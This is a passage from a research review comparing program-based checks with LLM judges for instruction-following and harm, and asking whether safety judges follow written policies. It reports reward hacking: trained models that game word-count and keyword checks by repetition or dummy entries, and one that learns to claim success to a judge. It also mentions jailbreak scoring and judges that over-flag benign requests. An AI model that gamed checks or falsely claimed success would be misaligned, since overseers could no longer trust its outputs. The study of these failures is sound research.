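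Other successors extend the checks to new settings. *IndicIFEval* (2026) adapts them to 14 Indian languages, whose scripts have no capital letters, so rules about capitalization make little sense. *ComplexIF* (2026) spreads constraints over a conversation, so a model may receive one in the first message and another as late as the seventh. It excludes 71 tasks because four of IFBench's constraint types can't be combined with free topics or other constraints. IFBench's constraints can seem contrived, as Pyatkin and colleagues concede, because they were chosen to be easy to check.

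### How much of an instruction is checkable

Two studies give a share, and their answers are far apart.

In *Models Recall What They Violate* (2026), models develop proposals over several turns under fixed requirements. Of the 234 hard constraints, 104 (44%) contain a number that a program can test against the proposal, such as a cap on the budget or the duration. This is probably close to the most that a program can check correctly, because a proposal may mention several sums of money and the program has to pick the right one.

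In Huang and colleagues' coding tasks, programs alone settled a much lower share of the verdicts, 13%, and GPT-5.2 was involved as a judge in the rest. They took many of the rules from instruction files in public software projects and kept only rules that someone could verify. Verifiable rules about code should suit a program well, but most still needed a judge.

One of the two figures is a share of constraints and the other is a share of verdicts. Neither comes from a sample of ordinary requests, where the share that a program can check could be even lower. Pyatkin and colleagues note that many constraints in real use have no easily verified answer.

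Qi and colleagues come closest to real use, with 707 instructions built on the system prompts of 50 working agents. They sorted each constraint by whether a program, a judge or both should check it, and constraints on meaning were the largest group. GPT-4o met 58.5% of the constraints but scored 87.0% on IFEval. A high score on constraints a program can check is therefore a poor predictor of how well a model follows the long instructions that developers write. GPT-4o was also the judge, so its 58.5% includes verdicts on its own responses.

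### Programs compared with judges and people

The cake and title examples show that people would sometimes overturn the programs' verdicts, but the IFEval paper does not report how often.

The closest measurement comes from *Veritas* (2026), in which coding agents write programs to check other agents' work on new tasks. On a set of command-line tasks called Terminal-Bench, the system's checks accepted only 45% of the reference solutions, which are supposed to be correct. The system erred mainly by rejecting good work. IFEval's functions should be far more accurate, because people wrote them to check a few simple properties, but a program's verdict can still be wrong.

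Peng, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *VerIF*, compared programs with judges. Each test item has an instruction and two responses, one of which breaks a constraint. They call length, format and keyword constraints "hard" and constraints on style and content "soft". The table shows how often each method picked the better response. (The items come from an older test set that is also called IFBench but is unrelated to the one by Pyatkin and colleagues.)

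| Method | Hard constraints | Soft constraints |
|---|---|---|
| Automatically written programs | 60.6% | 13.2% |
| QwQ-32B as judge | 31.5% | 48.1% |
| Qwen2.5-72B as judge | 19.7% | 45.3% |
| Programs for hard constraints, QwQ-32B for soft ones | 61.3% | 48.1% |

Most of these figures are below the 50% that random picking would achieve, presumably because a method gets no credit when it passes both responses instead of choosing one. Programs did about twice as well as the better judge on hard constraints but were nearly useless on soft ones. The judges had particular trouble with length and keywords.

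In IF-RewardBench, by contrast, judges did best on numerical and format constraints. Its judges were mostly newer, and the two tests define the categories differently. Those definitions can matter because a judge may easily see that a table is missing but be unable to tell 390 words from 400.

GPT-4o, not people, produced the labels in the test that Peng and colleagues used. Wen and colleagues criticize test sets that take their labels from models or scripts without human review, because errors in the labels then look like errors by the judge. This matters for interpreting the study by Pombal and colleagues, in which GPT-5 matched a program's verdict on 91% of constraints, because that figure measures agreement with a rule. If GPT-5 had failed a response consisting of "<<title>>", which the program would pass, the study would have counted this as a mistake, although most people would side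 with GPT-5. Programs are convenient for studying a judge's bias because their verdicts don't depend on which model wrote the response, but they can't show whether the judge agrees with people in cases where a rule and its purpose differ.

### Training on the checks

Developers also use these programs in reinforcement learning, where a model produces responses and becomes more likely to repeat those that earn a reward. A program takes so little compute that it can score millions of responses. It is also easy to exploit, because the model will learn anything that makes the program return true.

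Pyatkin and colleagues trained Tülu, an 8-billion-parameter model, in this way. They measured its general quality with AlpacaEval 2, in which an LLM judge compares answers to ordinary requests.

| Training | IFEval | IFBench | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 81.1 | 25.5 | 33.5 |
| Reward from programs only | 92.2 | 44.6 | 21.3 |
| Programs plus a preference model | 86.1 | 30 | 31.6 |

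The training made the model better at following constraints, including types it had never practiced, but its answers to ordinary requests became worse. In one extreme case, the prompt asked a math question about a flower shop and required certain keywords, bold sections and at least 972 words. The model repeated the keywords in bold over and over and did not solve the problem.

The researchers also had GPT-4.1 rate responses to the constrained prompts, with the constraints hidden. It gave higher ratings to the responses from before the training. This result is harder to interpret than the drop on AlpacaEval 2, because some constraints make a good answer impossible. For example, a tiramisu recipe that uses no word twice will be bad, and a judge that can't see the constraint will rate the response lower.

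The third row adds a reward model trained on human preferences. A response that met its constraint earned an extra point if the reward model scored it above 7, and otherwise lost half a point. This restored most of the lost quality but erased most of the gain on IFBench.

Guo and colleagues measured the exploitation with prompts that invite a shortcut, such as copying a placeholder, filling a list with dummy entries or repeating a letter to reach a word count. They counted how often a model took the shortcut. The rate peaked at 66% when programs supplied the whole reward. To reduce it, they added a separate LLM judge that checks only whether the response does what the user wanted. A response earns a reward only if it passes both this judge and the other checks. In the paper's main comparison, the extra judge cut the rate from 14.5% to 7.6%.

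A model trained without the extra judge scored 90.0% on IFEval, higher than any of the four models trained with it, but it often exploited the checks. So above a certain level, a better score on a program-checked test can mean worse responses. The measured rates of exploitation may be too low, because the trap prompts detect shortcuts with another set of fixed patterns, and a model could find a shortcut that the researchers had not thought of.

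A model trained with a judge can learn to claim success, as the one that He and colleagues trained did. That wouldn't work on a program that counts words. Peng and colleagues used programs to check hard constraints and a judge to check soft ones, and training with either alone gave clearly weaker results. Their version of Tülu improved from 68.4 to 84.5 on IFEval and from 7.9 to 22.0 on AlpacaEval 2. They started from an earlier stage of training, when the AlpacaEval score was low, so the gain doesn't prove that using both would have prevented the decline that Pyatkin and colleagues saw.

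### Matching refusal phrases

Harm research had an equally simple check for whether a jailbreak had worked. A program searched the response for phrases such as "I'm sorry" or "I cannot" and counted the attack as a success if it found none.

A keyword filter counts a response as safe if it contains a listed refusal phrase and as harmful otherwise. It therefore wrongly counts garbled text as harmful, along with refusals in another language or in words that are not on the list. It also counts a complete phishing email as safe if the email opens with an apology. In the human check for *Style Over Substance*, at least 41 of the filter's 51 changed verdicts must have been errors. The sample contained only changed verdicts, so this isn't an error rate for ordinary responses.

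The main problem is that many responses are neither refusals nor harmful, and a longer list of phrases would not solve it. Based on Claude Opus 5's refusal labels and Bin Safi's small human check, even a perfect refusal detector would have reported about twice as many successful attacks on Qwen 2.5 7B as people did, though only slightly more on Gemma 3 12B.

Researchers replaced phrase matching with models that grade the whole response, such as HarmBench's fine-tuned classifier and the prompted judges of JailbreakBench and StrongREJECT. These models can recognize a harmful answer that follows an apology, but their errors are harder to predict. With phrase matching, anyone can read the list of phrases and work out which responses it will misclassify.

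### Harms that a program can test

A program can test objectively for some narrow harms. A researcher can put an invented password in a model's system prompt, tell the model to keep it secret, and search the responses for it. A program can compare a response with a copyrighted book and count how many consecutive words match. It can also search a response for words on a list of slurs. With an agent, it can check the log to see whether the agent deleted a file or sent a payment without permission.

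These tests work because someone has defined the harm in advance as a property of the text or the log. Like IFEval's functions, they can miss real violations and flag acceptable text. A search for a password finds nothing if the model leaks it spelled backwards, and a list of slurs flags a news report that quotes one without insulting anybody.

Most harm has no definition that a program can check. In the phishing example, a program could flag any email that mentions a bank and a password, but it would also flag a notice warning customers about such emails. The two differ in what they would lead a reader to do. Intent and context matter too, since a security team may send the same phishing email to its own staff as a training exercise, with the company's consent.

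The consequences of a response are even harder to check from its text. Finding out whether instructions for a poison would work requires a laboratory, and whether they add anything to what the reader could easily find elsewhere depends on the reader. A researcher can test malicious code objectively by running it in a sealed environment and observing the result. But this test would disagree with the labels in *A Coin Flip for Safety* when the code doesn't run, because the annotators had to label even a failed attempt at malicious code as harmful.

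### A difference of kind or of proportion

Programs can check only part of instruction-following. IFEval and its successors make it look as if programs can check instruction-following but not harm, because they contain only constraints chosen for being checkable. Outside such sets, programs could check between 13% and at most 44% of what the researchers wanted to check, and the rest needed a judge. Tone, relevance and "do not overexplain" are as hard to check with a program as the harmfulness of a piece of advice.

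The evidence suggests that instruction-following and harmfulness each have a part that a program can check and a part that needs judgment, in different proportions. The checkable part is probably much smaller for harmfulness, though no study described here has measured it. Checking that part is also a less direct test of whether a response is harmful. A user who sets a limit of 80 words has stated the rule, so a program that counts words tests something the user asked for. A list of slurs is a researcher's substitute for harm, and how well it matches harm is itself a matter of judgment. A detailed written policy can make the match closer by stating what counts as harmful, if judges apply it as written.

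If a study takes its instruction-following labels from programs and its harm labels from people, its judges may do better on instruction-following simply because those labels are more consistent. A fairer comparison would leave out the constraints that code can check and have several people label both harmfulness and constraints such as tone and style. Researchers could then see how much of the gap in the judges' performance remains.

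## Whether a judge applies the written standard it is given

A detailed safety policy might turn harm judging into a form of instruction-following. Suppose a policy bans messages that impersonate a bank to obtain a password. A judge could then assess the phishing email from the start of the report without its own standard of harm, by checking only whether the email poses as a bank and asks for a password, both of which the original request required. If judges work this way, much of their disagreement with people about harm comes from vague or missing policies, and clearer ones would remove it. But a judge may apply the idea of harm it learned in training instead of the policy in its prompt.

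### Evidence that judges can check safety rules

*Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (2024) describes how OpenAI used written rules to grade safe behavior. A grader model answers yes or no to simple propositions, such as whether a response contains judgmental language about the user's request, and separate rules then determine how responses should rank. Mean accuracy on the propositions was 44% with the weakest of four grader sizes and 94% with the best, so clear rules are of little use with a weak judge. OpenAI chose a grader that it had trained only to be helpful, because that model was more precise at labeling disallowed content. Safety training may therefore make a model worse at applying a safety policy.

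*Reasoning over Boundaries* (2025) reports the highest agreement with people. GPT-4.1 and three expert annotators checked 1,200 responses, each against about 20 rules, which produced 24,720 judgments and a kappa of 0.86. If about half the rules were met, that kappa corresponds to 93% agreement, or one or two disagreements per response. Each annotator checked a different share of the responses, so the annotators' agreement with one another can't be measured for comparison. People who wrote the paper also took part in the human evaluation, and they presumably knew what each rule was meant to cover.

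In *SpecAlign* (2026), two doctoral students saw the judge's score for each rule and said whether they agreed with it. This is a weaker check because people may accept a plausible score that they would not have given themselves.

Some safety classifiers are designed for one fixed standard. OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* calls Llama Guard and ShieldGemma "prebaked" because they have built-in definitions of unsafe content. The two gpt-oss-safeguard models, introduced in OpenAI's *gpt-oss-safeguard technical report* (2025), instead reason from a policy that the user supplies. In an internal test, OpenAI gave them several policies at once and counted an answer as correct only if it matched the reference labels under every policy. CometAPI's *GPT-OSS-Safeguard*, a vendor's summary of the results, gives scores of 46.3% for the larger model and 43.6% for the smaller. The general models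 from which OpenAI built them scored 32.5% and 32.1%, and gpt-5-thinking scored 43.2%.

The scores look low because an answer counts as correct only if every label is right. If errors were independent across five policies, a score of 46.3% would mean about 86% accuracy on each policy. Training a model to read policies evidently helps, but OpenAI cautions, according to TechInformed, that classifiers trained on large labeled sets can still do better on some complex risks.

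### Thirteen judges and altered policies

These results don't show that the judges used the policy. A judge that ignores the policy will score just as well if the policy matches what the judge learned in training. In *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not*, Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026) tested whether judges use the policy by changing it while keeping the texts the same.

The researchers tested ten general models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and three safety classifiers, including gpt-oss-safeguard-20b. Their main data set has 779 requests in French, Arabic, Korean and Japanese. A second has 194 English requests that mention slang or events from after July 2025, and a third is a sample of 1,000 items from SORRY-Bench, which has human labels for responses. The main results concern users' requests, but they report the same pattern for responses.

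For the first two sets, professional annotators had marked whether a request touched on misinformation, self-harm, sex, child sexual exploitation, or violence and hate, and how severely. Under the base policy, neutral information about most of these topics is safe, while content that promotes harm is unsafe. Because the labels record topic and severity separately, the researchers could work out the correct answer under other policies without new labeling. They wrote three:

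- A mixed policy makes everything about self-harm safe and everything about sex unsafe.
- A stricter policy makes any mention of the five topics unsafe, including "Where can I find resources on self-harm?"
- A deliberately absurd policy makes any mention of a ball sport unsafe and everything else safe.

Removing the base policy from the prompt changed average accuracy by no more than 0.02. Under the mixed and stricter policies, more than 15% of verdicts on the four-language set should have changed, but judges changed only about 5%, so they made at most a third of the necessary changes. Accuracy fell by up to 0.15.

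The 15% figure assumes that the judge's original verdicts were right. A judge that already called neutral questions about self-harm unsafe wouldn't need to change those verdicts under the stricter policy. But such errors would have raised its accuracy under that policy, and its accuracy fell.

The researchers then removed the idea of safety from the task by having the judges sort requests into "A" and "B", using the same topics and dividing lines. This barely changed performance with the base policy. With the altered policies, the judges changed more than twice as many verdicts as before, though still fewer than they should have. Misunderstanding the policies therefore can't fully explain the original result.

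However, the new prompt changed more than the class names. The original prompt has the judge decide whether content is of low or high severity, then convert that into "safe" or "unsafe". The A/B prompt instead states directly what belongs in each class. Some of the improvement may come from these simpler instructions. Keeping the new layout but restoring the words "safe" and "unsafe" could test this.

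### What a learned boundary explains

Alloula and colleagues conclude that judges rely on a safety boundary learned in training, which a prompt can't easily change. AI companies' policies have much in common, so an ordinary policy mostly repeats what the judge has already learned. If a researcher writes a different policy, the judge may still apply the usual standard without the researcher noticing.

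The results for the ball-sports policy complicate this explanation. Most judges applied it with more than 95% accuracy to texts about sports and other subjects. Most also applied it correctly to the four-language set, where every request should count as safe because none mentions sports. Under the base policy, 310 of those 779 requests (40%) are unsafe. So most judges would call hateful or sexual requests safe under an absurd policy, but their verdicts barely changed when a familiar policy was edited in a few places. Perhaps the familiar list of topics leads them to apply the usual standard despite the edits.

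Some judges behave more as if they had a fixed boundary between safe and unsafe requests. The Claude models wrongly called 15% to 35% of the requests unsafe under the ball-sports policy, and two small models, one of them a safety classifier from NVIDIA, also made errors on more than 15%. GPT-5.2 was among the judges that adapted most to the other altered policies, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 was among those that adapted least. How much a judge adapted was not significantly related to how well it agreed with people under the base policy, so the usual validation, which measures that agreement, can't identify judges that will follow an unusual policy.

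Two altered policies are also a small sample, and these two are crude. Few organizations would want a judge to call encouragement of suicide safe, and a developer might be glad that its model resists doing so. Alloula and colleagues give a more realistic example, a standard under which questions about alcohol are unsafe in some countries and acceptable in others, but they did not test one like it.

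Judges received two to four labeled examples in the prompt to test whether examples help. In some runs, the labels were swapped. The table gives the average F1 score.

| Examples in the prompt | Four-language set | English set | SORRY-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.68 | 0.57 | 0.69 |
| Correct labels | 0.71 | 0.59 | 0.65 |
| Swapped labels | 0.69 | 0.58 | 0.57 |

Swapping the labels in the examples did not hurt the judges' performance on the first two sets, so the judges can't have been learning the standard from the examples. The drop on SORRY-Bench comes from a minority of judges. This result further weakens the objection to the idea that swapped labels explain JUDGE-BENCH's DICES scores.

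The judges did use information they lacked when the prompt supplied it. For English requests, average F1 rose by 0.06 when the prompt explained the new slang or event. The judges also changed their verdicts more often on requests with rare words, which suggests that a judge is easier to influence on subjects it knows less about.

### Strict and lenient versions of a policy

*Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (Weng, Feng and Xie, 2026) found judges much more responsive. The judges read records of AI agents' actions and labeled each record safe or unsafe. A strict policy and a lenient one covered the same risks but set different thresholds, such as "any violation" versus "clear and significant violations". The researchers also reworded a policy, and three annotators confirmed that the new versions kept its meaning. The last column below excludes changes expected from rerunning the same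 prompt.

| Judge | Verdicts changed, strict to lenient | Verdicts changed by equivalent rewrites, beyond noise |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 70.5% | 3.5% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 61.5% | 1.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 59.0% | −0.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 35.0% | 7.6% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 32.0% | 3.6% |

All but one of the 516 changes in the first column went from "unsafe" to "safe", as they should have. The policy clearly affected these judges' verdicts, but they may not have applied it accurately. People labeled the records under both a strict and a lenient standard, and Weng and colleagues chose their sample so that the two labels differ for half of the records. If the 200 records in this test have the same split, about 100 verdicts should have changed. DeepSeek changed 141, so at least 41 of its changes would be on records that people labeled the same way under both standards. Claude Haiku changed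 64, so it would have missed at least 36. The comparison is rough because the annotators may have worked from different wording.

These judges changed many more verdicts than those of Alloula and colleagues, partly because many of the records were borderline. Models may also have less settled standards for agents' actions than for self-harm or sex.

In the table, the change of threshold had more than four times the effect of the equivalent rewrites, even for Gemini. This contradicts the statement by Weng and colleagues that judges react to meaningful and meaningless changes "with comparable strength". The largest effect of any single kind of rewrite was 10.4%, for Gemini when the sentence structure changed. (The paper's abstract gives 9.1%, which is DeepSeek's figure when the policy's exceptions moved to the front.) For GPT-5.6 Sol, the most capable judge tested, equivalent rewrites had no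 effect beyond noise.

When a judge changes its verdict, the new one can be better. In one of the paper's examples, a judge calls an agent unsafe even though the agent correctly refused an illegal request. When the exceptions come first, the judge changes its verdict to "safe", which seems to be right.

### Judging against published specifications

Some developers publish model specifications, which set out how their models should behave. In *SpecEval*, Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash check responses against individual statements from these documents. One OpenAI statement, which can be checked much like a word limit, asks for refusals of about one sentence, without preaching. In one case, a user asked for a message from a fake recruiter that would trick a marketing manager into entering his details on a fake application page. All three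 judges passed GPT-4.1's one-line refusal and failed the longer, disapproving ones from the other two models.

To compare the judges with people, Ahmed and colleagues had three crowdworkers label whether 60 responses complied with one statement from OpenAI's specification. The average kappa, calculated from their figures, is 0.07 between two people and 0.14 between a judge and a person. They conclude that judges agree with people at least as well as people agree with each other. But people agreed barely more than by chance, so exceeding that level means little. Most responses complied, which lowers kappa, and 60 responses are too few to distinguish 0.07 from 0.14.

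*Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (Zhang, Sleight and colleagues, 2025) gave three judges OpenAI's complete specification and 5,000 responses to requests that force a choice between two values. Claude Sonnet 4 flagged 48.1% of the responses as problematic, Gemini 2.5 Pro 36.5% and o3 35.5%. Pairs of judges agreed on 68% to 77% of responses, and Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two raters, was 0.42 across all three. The labels are fairly balanced, so the low kappa reflects real disagreement.

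The researchers checked the disagreements and judged that most came from different readings of the specification, not from carelessness. One user asked for a homeschool science curriculum without evolution or climate change. o3 accepted the response because it contained nothing false, while Claude Sonnet 4 objected that leaving out established theories violated the requirement of factual accuracy. In another case, o3 objected that an explanation of how banks assess loans had no disclaimer about financial advice. The study has no human labels, but people could defend either reading in both cases. Even a long specification can therefore leave judges to decide questions that a written policy is meant to settle.

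### Whether instruction-following judges do the same

None of the studies described here changed an instruction-following rubric the way Alloula and colleagues changed a safety policy. The most direct evidence is a 2025 study by Murugadoss and colleagues, which Alloula and colleagues cite. It found that the best judges do better without a rubric or task instructions, which suggests that they already have their own standard. But that study wasn't specifically about instruction-following, and rubrics did help judges on BiGGen Bench.

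Some results from earlier sections also look like substitution. Judges on IF-RewardBench favored the user's instruction when the system prompt should have taken priority, and weaker judges on LLMBar preferred polished responses to ones that followed the instruction. In both cases, the judge may have applied a general idea of a good answer instead of the standard it was given. This is less likely with a plain word limit, because a judge probably hasn't learned a different meaning of "80 words". Researchers could still test for it with a rubric that accepts responses up to 15% over an 80-word limit, then check whether judges pass a 90-word email.

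Alloula and colleagues found no significant correlation between their general models' IFEval scores and the models' performance as safety judges. A positive correlation would be expected if judging harm against a policy were simply instruction-following. But with only ten models, a correlation would have to exceed about 0.63 to be significant.

People don't apply a written standard uniformly either. In *LLM-as-a-Judge & Reward Model* (2024), pairs of Korean annotators scored responses from 1 to 5 with a detailed rubric, a reference answer and half an hour of training. Their scores matched only 52.2% of the time and were more than two points apart 17.1% of the time.

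### When the policy and the rater disagree

Human raters can also apply their own view instead of a policy. Suppose a policy and the common view of harm give different labels to 150 of 1,000 responses. The table shows how often a judge and a human rater would agree if each applied one of the two standards perfectly.

| | Rater applies the policy | Rater applies the common view |
|---|---|---|
| Judge applies the policy | 100% | 85% |
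| Judge applies the common view | 85% | 100% |

If the raters have drifted from the policy, a judge that ignores it gets a higher agreement score than one that follows it. When a study reports only agreement, readers can't tell whether the judge and raters both followed the policy or both ignored it.

Ahmed and colleagues describe a case in which the judges followed the text. Under an OpenAI statement, the assistant should try to prevent imminent harm but avoid advice that could injure someone if carried out badly. A user whose friend lay unconscious beside a pool, with an ambulance on the way, asked how to perform CPR. Three models gave instructions, and all three judges marked them as non-compliant. The researchers consider this a failure to see the purpose of the rule, and most people would probably agree that giving the instructions was the less harmful choice. But the crowdworkers also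 had to judge compliance only by the statement. If one of them had marked the CPR instructions as compliant, the judges' measured agreement with people would have been lower even though the judges had applied the statement as instructed.

Whether the judges were wrong depends on what the label is for. A developer checking whether its models obey the specification needs the literal verdict, which can also reveal a badly written rule. For a researcher measuring harm, the same verdict is a false positive.

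Reporting agreement separately for responses where the policy differs from the common view would show whether a judge applies the policy. In the example, a judge that ignores the policy agrees with policy-following raters on 85% of all responses, but on none of the 150 where the policy and the common view differ.
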